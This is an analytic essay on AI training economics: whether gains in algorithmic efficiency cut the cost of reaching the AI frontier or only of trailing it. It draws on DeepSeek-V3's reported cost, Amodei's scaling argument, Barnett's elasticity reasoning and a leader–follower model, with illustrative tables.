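# Whether algorithmic efficiency lowers the cost of reaching the AI frontier or only of trailing it

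## Training cost, algorithmic efficiency and the meaning of "the frontier"

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It rises every year, so a model of any given ability becomes cheaper to train, and people disagree about who gains from that. The disagreement became public in January 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training it at about $6 million. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), that figure challenged common assumptions about what it takes to work at the frontier and, together with the low prices DeepSeek charged for a second model, R1, caused technology shares to fall sharply. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that American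 limits on chip exports may be speeding up Chinese progress, while engineers in China find ways to do more with less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) took DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that capability could keep rising even if computing power stopped growing. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued instead that DeepSeek's result fit an ordinary trend of falling costs, and that the leading companies spend such savings on smarter models, so the cost of staying in front keeps rising.

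Part of this quarrel is about facts. Another part is about the word "cost", which people use for several different quantities.

### Compute and what it buys

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of text (a word or piece of a word), counting only the parameters used on that token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, a design called mixture of experts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

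*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and reaches a similar total, 2.9 × 10²⁴. Its estimates also show why compute is a steadier unit than money. It puts the chip time at 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, but the cost at $2.9 million, about half DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour.

Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably the first run to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of known models is xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

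AI models become smoothly more capable as they are trained with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Amodei, who helped to document these laws while at OpenAI, illustrates them with made-up numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so going from 20 to 40 percent costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40 to 60 percent costs an extra $90 million.

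Developers spend this compute in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. The second stage is further training, which since 2024 has relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Early in 2025 this second stage was still cheap for every developer, and Amodei thought that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. But by July 2025 xAI had put as much compute into reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as into pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a second-hand account. For DeepSeek-V3, released seven months earlier, the training that followed pretraining and the extension of the model's reading length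 took less than 0.2% of the chip time. A training compute figure that omits the second stage is a fair approximation for most models of 2024 but can be badly wrong for later ones.

### Why the price of a given result falls

The standard illustration comes from image recognition. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out. The figures go back to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which took the lowest price achieved in each year: $1,112.6 at the start and $4.6 at the end. (The index calls this a 223-fold fall. Its own prices give about 242.)

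Over those four years, chips improved in price-performance, meaning a dollar bought more operations. Methods also improved in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same accuracy took fewer operations. Heim and Pilz report a long-run trend for each in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. Over four years, that is a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from methods, or about 160 combined. This is close to the observed 242, given how rough such averages are, and it suggests that better methods accounted for most of the gain. The split matters because the two kinds of gain spread differently. Developers have to buy new chips, and a government can forbid the sale, but a better method can spread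 through a published paper unless its inventor keeps it secret.

Developers measure an improvement by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds improvements with multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and occasionally finds one of about 10. If the improvements don't interfere with each other, four with multipliers of 1.2 combine to give about 2.1, roughly the same saving as one with a multiplier of 2.

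On his made-up scaling curve, an efficiency multiplier of 2 would let a developer train the 40 percent model for $5 million instead of $10 million. Alternatively, the developer could still spend $10 million and get the model that used to cost $20 million, which scores about 46 percent. This second option is the idea behind effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. The developer's effective compute doubles even though it uses the same amount of actual compute.

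Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of algorithmic efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance for every developer, including the richest. Both follow from the same shift of the curve, and both sides in the DeepSeek dispute can accept them. The two sides disagree about which effect dominates once leaders and followers have both responded.

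Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their multiplier grows with the size of the training run, so they benefit the biggest spenders most. In the simple picture, the multiplier is the same at every size.

The word "algorithmic" is also slightly misleading, because better training data lowers the compute needed just as better algorithms do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore prefers "software progress" in its newsletter essay on the subject. Developers now filter their text heavily, mix it carefully and add synthetic material aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Epoch suspects that most of the measured gain comes from data, though it is not sure the numbers add up. If it is right, some of the apparent gain in efficiency depends on spending that a count of FLOP leaves out. According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend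 billions on data.

Distillation is one of two other ways to get a capable model without following the scaling curve. It trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, and can take very little compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability for 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Because distillation needs a teacher, it lowers the cost of reproducing an existing level of capability but doesn't let anyone go past the best model already trained.

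Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and train further. Whoever downloads them gets the model's capability without paying to train it, and Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer cannot undo the release.

### Three costs under one word

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. Because it moves, "the cost of reaching the frontier" is ambiguous without a date.

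Training cost can mean the current cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, as with the ImageNet prices. It can also mean the cost of the frontier, which is the cost of training a model equal to the best one at the time, or the cost of being a given number of months behind, such as the cost of matching today the best model of a year ago.

The cost of matching an older model can fall sharply while the cost of training a leading one rises. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of the strongest language models of 2019, for about $43,000. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy beat its score on a bundle of 22 tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less (quoted in Willison, 2026). Over nearly the same period, the cost of training a leading model rose from tens of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Using Epoch AI's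 estimates up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run costs about ten times what GPT-4 did in 2023. These estimates rest on different accounting methods and have wide margins of error, but no plausible correction would reverse either trend.

The cost of being a fixed time behind the leader is less intuitive, but we can calculate it using the same made-up scaling curve. We assume that the leader starts by spending $100 million and doubles its spending every year, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and everyone has the same methods.

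| Year | Cost of the frontier (the leader's spending) | Frontier score | Cost of a fixed 60 percent | Cost of matching the leader of one year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | 60% | $100M | n/a |
| 1 | $200M | 76% | $33M | $33M |
| 2 | $400M | 91% | $11M | $67M |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the leader's spending doubles, a fixed capability becomes three times cheaper each year, but the cost of staying one year behind the frontier doubles. That cost equals last year's frontier training bill divided by one year's efficiency gain, so it grows as fast as the leader's spending. A follower with a steady budget of $40 million could match year-old models in year 1 but not in year 2. If the leader's spending were flat, the same follower could stay one year behind indefinitely.

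DeepSeek-V3 shows how easily the three costs are confused. RAND called it a "GPT-4-level" model when GPT-4 was 21 months old, which makes the $6 million the cost of a fixed capability. DeepSeek described the model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it counted among the leading closed models, and this suggests that $6 million was the cost of reaching the frontier. Amodei described it as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, which makes the same sum the cost of trailing the frontier.

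They could differ so widely because the frontier is not really a single number either. Amodei concedes that the scaling curve is a crude average over models with different strengths, and he thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained well ahead in real-world programming, regardless of test scores. Whether a cheap model has "reached the frontier" therefore depends on which tests are used to measure capability, and a developer can match the leaders on some tests while trailing on others.

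### What a training bill leaves out

The $6 million is a final-run cost, the price of the computation for the training run that produced the released model. It excludes research, failed runs, staff and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek disclosed in its report that it assumed a chip rental rate of $2 an hour and left out earlier research and experiments. Large developers also do experimental runs to prepare for the final one. Epoch AI calls these "derisking runs" in its breakdown of OpenAI's computing bill.

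Estimates that count only the final training run usually leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Briefly's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost*, a short summary of an Epoch AI analysis, puts final training at about 10 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development budget and reports a similar pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Company-wide totals are larger still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

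Much of the shock of January 2025 came from comparing the cost of a final training run with the spending of whole companies. Amodei objected on these grounds to the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, cost "a few $10M's" to train. On a like-for-like comparison, the gap shrinks from a factor of hundreds to roughly ten or less. The final-run cost is useful for estimating what one more model will cost a developer who already has the chips, the staff and a working recipe. It does not measure what a newcomer would have to spend to reach that position.

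Training cost is also separate from inference cost, the cost of the computation a finished model uses to answer queries. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every query. The two tend to fall together because many of the same improvements reduce both. For example, a model that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters needs fewer operations both in training and in answering queries. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at roughly a tenth of the price to customers. But a low price to customers is weak evidence that a model was cheap to train, because a company can sell below cost to win users, or spend more on training a smaller model so that it is cheap to run.

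## The argument that leaders spend the savings on better models

Most of Amodei's essay on DeepSeek is about American limits on chip exports, but he begins with costs, because the case for the limits depends on them. If cheap training were enough to reach the frontier, keeping chips out of China would achieve little. His argument has four premises:

1. More spending on training buys smoothly more capability, as on his made-up scaling curve for coding tasks.
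2. An innovation shifts the whole curve, so every level of capability gets cheaper by the same factor. He guesses that a year's innovations together are worth a factor of about 4.
3. Every leading developer finds such innovations or adopts them. If DeepSeek had methods that American companies lacked, he expected developers in both countries to apply them soon to models costing billions of dollars.
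4. A smarter model is worth so much that developers put the savings into more capability.

He concluded that efficiency gains make it cheaper to match a fixed capability but not to reach the frontier. He expected spending on the best models to keep rising until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He thought reaching that point would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Soon afterwards he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that several companies would now make models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply. He also expected several companies, probably including DeepSeek, to spend much more on much more powerful models.

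The factor of 4, Amodei's new guess at how far the curve shifts each year, seems to include gains in hardware and engineering efficiency as well as better algorithms. His team's 2020 estimate of about 1.68 times a year counted only algorithms, as he points out, and he thinks algorithmic progress has sped up since. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 1.49 times a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dividing 4 by 1.49 leaves about 2.7 times a year for better methods.

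Amodei has a stake in this argument because his company earns its money by having better models than cheaper rivals, and the export controls he advocates would hold some of those rivals back. He denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition, but he also writes that companies in democracies must have better models than Chinese companies. In the interview with Schneider, he called for a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. He also gave a safety reason: American developers with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making their systems safe.

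None of this makes the argument wrong. Outsiders can check most of it against public data. On premise 4, Amodei has knowledge as well as a motive, since he is one of the few people who decide how much a leading developer spends on training. Claims that rest on his word alone, such as what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, need the most caution.

### What the first three premises leave open

Each of the first three premises has critics, who say for example that returns to compute may diminish faster than Amodei's curve implies, or that some innovations help large developers more than small ones. Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish how a developer will use its efficiency gains. A developer whose efficiency has quadrupled can either cut its bill to a quarter or spend as much as before and, on Amodei's curve, gain 12 points. If the leaders all cut their bills, the frontier would stop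 advancing and become cheaper to reach, and a developer with a small budget could soon reach it.

Amodei writes that the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", which on its own would leave spending unchanged. He also writes that shifts in the curve typically cause companies to spend more. His conclusion that the frontier does not get cheaper holds even if spending stays flat, and if spending rises, the frontier gets more expensive.

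His own curve helps to work out what decides between these outcomes. The score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in spending multiplied by efficiency:

score = constant + 20 × log₁₀(spending × efficiency)

Multiplying efficiency by 4 adds 12 points at every level of spending. The gain from extra spending stays the same. Doubling spending from $100 million to $200 million, for example, adds 6 points both before and after the innovation. So a developer that values every point equally has no reason to change its budget, and the whole saving goes into a better model. If each point is worth $10 million, extra spending stops paying for itself at about $87 million whatever the efficiency, because an extra dollar adds 8.7 points divided by current spending in dollars.

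Spending rises if points near the top of the scale are worth more than points lower down. If they are worth less, because customers already have about as much capability as they can use, spending falls and the frontier does become cheaper. Amodei clearly thinks the higher points are worth more. He suggests that another factor of 10 in spending may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. But whether the higher points are worth more depends on what people will pay for, which a scaling law can't show.

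Competition gives leaders another reason not to keep the savings as profit. When several companies can make a model of a given quality, none of them can charge much for it. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei agreed that such a company would fall behind and lose its customers. Epoch AI similarly argues that leads are too short for a company to hold its market unless it keeps improving its models or competes on something else. This pressure would remain even if customers cared only a little about each improvement, as long as they could easily switch to the best model.

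### Why the Jevons paradox is a weak guide

Many people who rejected the idea that DeepSeek would reduce demand for chips, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, and the extra demand for it used more coal than the efficiency saved. Economists call this extra demand a rebound effect.

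Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI written weeks after DeepSeek released R1, also expects better algorithms to increase spending on AI compute, both in real terms and as a share of the economy. But he thinks the Jevons paradox is a poor argument for it. Economists dispute whether it holds even in modern energy markets, where most studies find a rebound too small to cancel the saving. And what happens with energy need not happen with AI, since no economic law fixes how people respond to greater efficiency. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs.

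According to Barnett, the key factor is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how readily buyers switch toward a good when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the price of AI falls by three quarters and other prices stay the same, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on other things rises fourfold at an elasticity of 2, stays the same at 1, and halves at 0.5. Economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods if the elasticity is above 1 and a gross complement if it is below 1.

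The elasticity can also change over time, and Barnett provides the best evidence against his own forecast. The economist William Nordhaus found that the real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers still grew from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share then declined after the dot-com boom collapsed, even though computation kept getting cheaper, and it was about 0.6 percent when Barnett wrote. A forecast made in 1999 by extrapolating from the previous forty years would have been wrong. Barnett's tentative explanation is saturation. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little because a person can use only one at a time.

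Barnett expects AI to escape this pattern because it can replace labor. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP, roughly a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware, so demand for a system that could do most people's jobs could grow a great deal before the market was saturated. He accepts that spending will fall if AI stalls at roughly the level of a chatbot, because better algorithms would then mostly make chatbots cheaper to produce. Barnett and the people who expect spending to fall could therefore agree on all the efficiency figures and still disagree about spending, because they disagree about what AI will be able to do in ten years.

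Barnett's historical evidence about AI itself is weaker than he suggests. The compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell by about a factor of 3 a year while spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold, and he says this directly contradicts the idea that efficiency reduces spending. It does show that efficiency doesn't always reduce total spending, but spending might have risen even faster without the efficiency gains. ChatGPT's success, for example, would have attracted investment either way. Barnett is also explaining total spending on AI compute, including the chips that serve customers, which could grow enormously while the cost of training the best model stayed flat.

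Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how the use of language models by other companies' software responds to price, with data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. They estimate short-run price elasticities just above one, so if the price falls by 10 percent, usage rises by slightly more than 10 percent and total spending barely changes. They see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". (Their estimates are of the ordinary elasticity of demand, not Barnett's elasticity of substitution, though the dividing line is 1 for both.)

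This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it looks, because it mostly shows that cheaper service for existing uses is not driving the boom. In a later version of the work, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 1.1, that would only double spending, and actual spending has risen much faster. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It links the growth in demand to coding and to agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Better models opened up uses that a short-run elasticity leaves out.

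An earlier talk on the same research offers similar evidence. Its abstract, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), reports that the average price customers pay, weighted by usage, stayed relatively flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. So customers seem to have taken much of the improvement as better models rather than lower bills. I would not expect that if customers already had all the capability they wanted.

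### What the leaders have spent

The broadest measure of spending is the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts it at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for all of 2026, up from about $640 billion in January.

Most of this capital spending does not pay for training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Although capital spending is a good measure of how much money is going into AI, it is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier model.

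Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to *Trends in AI*, because chips have improved too. Budgets would have stayed level if leaders had only reinvested their savings, so this increase in spending came on top of any gains from better methods. Multiplying the growth in compute by Barnett's factor of 3 for those methods gives about fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute.

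The trend is less certain for recent models, because developers of closed models have mostly stopped publishing the information needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI says its data on these models are limited after early 2025. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, and in July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which was then a year old.

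OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, and 400,000 more are due to come online for whatever follows, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

We can't calculate training compute from a chip count without knowing how long the run lasted. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run used 30 percent of that capacity, one month comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and five months to about 10²⁷. That range runs from less than half of Grok 4's total to about twice it. So OpenAI's statement is good evidence that its own runs are growing again, but it does not show that the fivefold trend has continued.

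### GPT-5 and the difference between the largest model and the best

Each new generation of GPT before GPT-5 had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI has not published the figures that would confirm this.

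The saving came from post-training, the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning had become much more effective. Epoch AI gives the example of a model like GPT-4.5 that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The final run would then cost $22 million instead of $202 million, about a ninefold saving. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

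If leaders put their savings into capability, we would expect OpenAI to have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It did not, and Epoch AI thinks it could not have done so in time. Scaling up post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems, which somebody has to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

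GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that a better model costs more to train, and it shows that developers can't always reinvest a large saving immediately. Amodei had allowed for something like this when he described a temporary "crossover point" at which a new kind of training was still cheap for everyone. The exception was also short. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and if OpenAI's description of Astra is accurate, the prediction came true within a year.

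A footnote in the same Epoch AI article is stronger evidence against the usual account of rising costs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold growth each year would have raised compute more than fiftyfold over that period. The fivefold trend follows the models trained with the most compute, which were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

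The relevant models here are the best ones, because they set the frontier. A model with three times GPT-4's compute cost at most about three times as much to train, and less if its developer had newer chips. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model therefore rose slowly between 2023 and 2025, and may hardly have risen at all, while capability improved a great deal. This fits Amodei's claim that savings go into smarter models, but not his claim that they typically lead companies to spend more, at least if we count only the run that produced the released model.

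GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on the rest of development grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI.

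### Reinvested savings or new money

Rising budgets alone do not show that developers reinvest their savings. A developer that keeps its budget flat and uses a better method to train a better model has already reinvested all of its savings. Any increase in the budget has to come from customers or investors. Leaders may have spent more simply because investors were generous, and most of the extra money may have gone to serving users.

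Serving users took a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's total compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after giving a larger share to research and development in 2024.

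But the total grew so fast that research compute must have grown as well. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Even if it had used all of them for research, half of 1.7 million would still be more than twice as many. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a separate interview with Dwarkesh Patel that developers are now moving compute from serving users back to research. No published breakdown for 2026 confirms the shift. Patel's firm also sells analysis to the industry, so he has an interest in the boom.

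It is harder to tell how much of the spending depended on easy money. In late October 2026, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion, down from $24.5 billion a year earlier, and Amazon and Meta were also spending more cash than they took in. Even so, the four companies hardly changed their plans. Fitzgerald records a combined spending forecast of $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, and Microsoft attributed its own cut to late deliveries.

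This suggests that the companies expected a return and were not just spending spare cash. Alphabet was planning to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion. But they could still raise money, so a better test would be a year in which neither profits nor investors could pay for larger training runs. AI has not had such a year since the boom began. If premise 4 is right, developers in that position would stop increasing their budgets but would still use better methods to train better models.

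In Amodei's 2025 essay, only a company's finances limit what it spends on training, but in his interview with Patel, he said diminishing returns limit it too. He imagined a developer that buys $100 billion of compute a year, uses half of it for training and half to serve customers, and earns $150 billion in revenue. Patel asked why the developer wouldn't put more into training. Amodei answered that raising the share from 50 to 70 percent would cost another $20 billion and make the training run only 1.4 times as large. On his made-up curve from 2025, that is a gain of about 3 points. The developer might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers.

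He therefore expects training to take a substantial share of compute, but nowhere near all of it, and he treats 50 percent as a convenient round number. The share also depends on customers, because a developer has to order compute before it knows how much demand there will be, and unexpectedly high demand leaves less for research. If demand comes a year late, the developer may go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has been more cautious about buying compute than some of its rivals for this reason.

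If leaders spend a fairly steady share of their compute on training, the cost of the frontier depends mainly on how much revenue and investment they can attract. Efficiency still matters indirectly, because better methods produce a better model, which brings in customers who help pay for a larger run. Premise 4 then holds as long as better models keep bringing in more money.

The growth cannot continue at this rate for long. Epoch AI expects investors to increase funding in steps, checking the returns before each one. It also estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing a model. In May 2026 Epoch AI put total spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. After that, fourfold annual growth in their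 compute would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Amodei also told Patel that developers will eventually spend roughly the same amount on each new model as on the last, while algorithms keep improving. The cost of reaching the frontier would then stop rising, but it would not fall.

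## A model of a leader and a follower with a smaller budget

If leaders keep spending the same amount on each new model while methods improve, developers with smaller budgets will also train better models every year. Pilz and colleagues built a simple economic model to work out whether those developers ever catch up. Most of this economic model comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. They thought it was only partly right that companies with huge datasets would lose their advantage if AI systems could learn from fewer examples. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to compute in a long paper from 2023 and a shorter version for the AAAI conference in 2025.

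### How the model works

In the long paper, Pilz and colleagues turn money into performance in two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on training, and the price-performance of hardware determines how many operations *b* that buys. Algorithmic efficiency then determines the performance *p* that a training run of *b* operations produces:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve shifts left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect).

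The formal part of the paper ends here. To rank developers, we also have to assume that more input always improves performance, as Tucker and colleagues explicitly do for data. Under that assumption, if all developers share the same curve, the one that spends the most has the best model at every date, no matter how fast the curve moves. Pilz and colleagues call their curves conceptual and make no claim about the slopes, so the model shows that leaders can stay ahead while AI gets cheaper, but not by how much.

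To show how a new ability spreads, they imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI tools into their products, spend a moderate amount and don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small projects. At first, nobody's budget is large enough to reach "Capability X". Efficiency gains bring it within reach of the large investors, then the secondary actors and finally individuals, but by then the large investors have reached a better capability.

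This model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and that nobody can use an AI model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues know that none of these assumptions is true. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. They also keep methods to themselves. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that by then methods spread mainly when employees changed companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which their own teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do.

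The third assumption favors leaders, so dropping it helps everyone else. A small company can pay to use a leader's model over the internet, download one with open weights, or steal one. Some of these corrections help leaders and others help followers, and Heim and Pilz conclude that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

### When a lead matters

A lead in performance can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the task.

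Some tasks have a threshold. A self-driving car is not a mass-market product until it is good enough to drive safely, and then it suddenly becomes very valuable. If an efficiency gain lifts only one or two companies over the threshold, Tucker and colleagues point out, the market becomes more concentrated even though the technology has become cheaper for everyone. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about new abilities in language models. The large investors have little competition, or even a monopoly, until further gains let others across. (Most thresholds are gradual, they add. Models did not learn to write coherent sentences overnight.)

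Other tasks have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Near a ceiling, efficiency gains do little for the leader but keep helping followers, who gradually catch up. A ceiling can be technical, where a model has learned everything its training data can teach, or practical, where better performance would not make the system more useful. For example, better recognition of rare words doesn't help the owner of a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands. Nobody knows how close today's most valuable uses of AI are to either kind of ceiling. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, the technical kind had appeared only in a toy experiment.

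A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching inconvenient. Tucker and colleagues observe that the same improvement is worth more to a company with more users. If a better recommendation system raises engagement by 5 percent, a company with a hundred million users gains far more than one with a million. Large companies therefore have a reason to pay for improvements that a small company could not justify.

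In zero-sum competition, the reward depends on being better than an opponent, so even a tiny lead can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of high-speed trading, lawsuits and entertainment companies competing for the same audience. Tucker and colleagues conclude that in a pure winner-take-all market where everyone has the same algorithms, efficiency gains don't change who wins because they don't change how companies rank.

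People can therefore agree on how fast AI is getting cheaper but disagree about whether followers are catching up in any way that matters. A model probably doesn't need to be very capable to sort routine email about as well as it can be done, and many models will soon do it equally well. Finding a flaw in a bank's software before a criminal's model does is much closer to a zero-sum contest.

### Putting numbers on the lag

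Pilz and colleagues don't estimate how far behind a follower will be, but a few extra assumptions are enough to calculate it. The formulas below are an illustration and do not come from their paper.

We assume that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year and that everyone gets the improvements at once. The leader's training compute grows by a factor *k* each year, and capability depends only on effective compute. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of a × k each year. *T* years ago, it was smaller than today by a factor of (a × k)^T. A follower who wants to match that older level with today's methods therefore needs this share of the leader's present compute:

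share = 1 / (a × k)^T

Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so we set k = 5. Estimates of *a* vary widely, so the table uses three values.

| Age of the leader's level to match | Share needed if a = 3 | Share needed if a = 10 | Share needed if a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 51% | 38% | 32% |
| 6 months | 26% | 14% | 10% |
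| 1 year | 6.7% | 2% | 1% |

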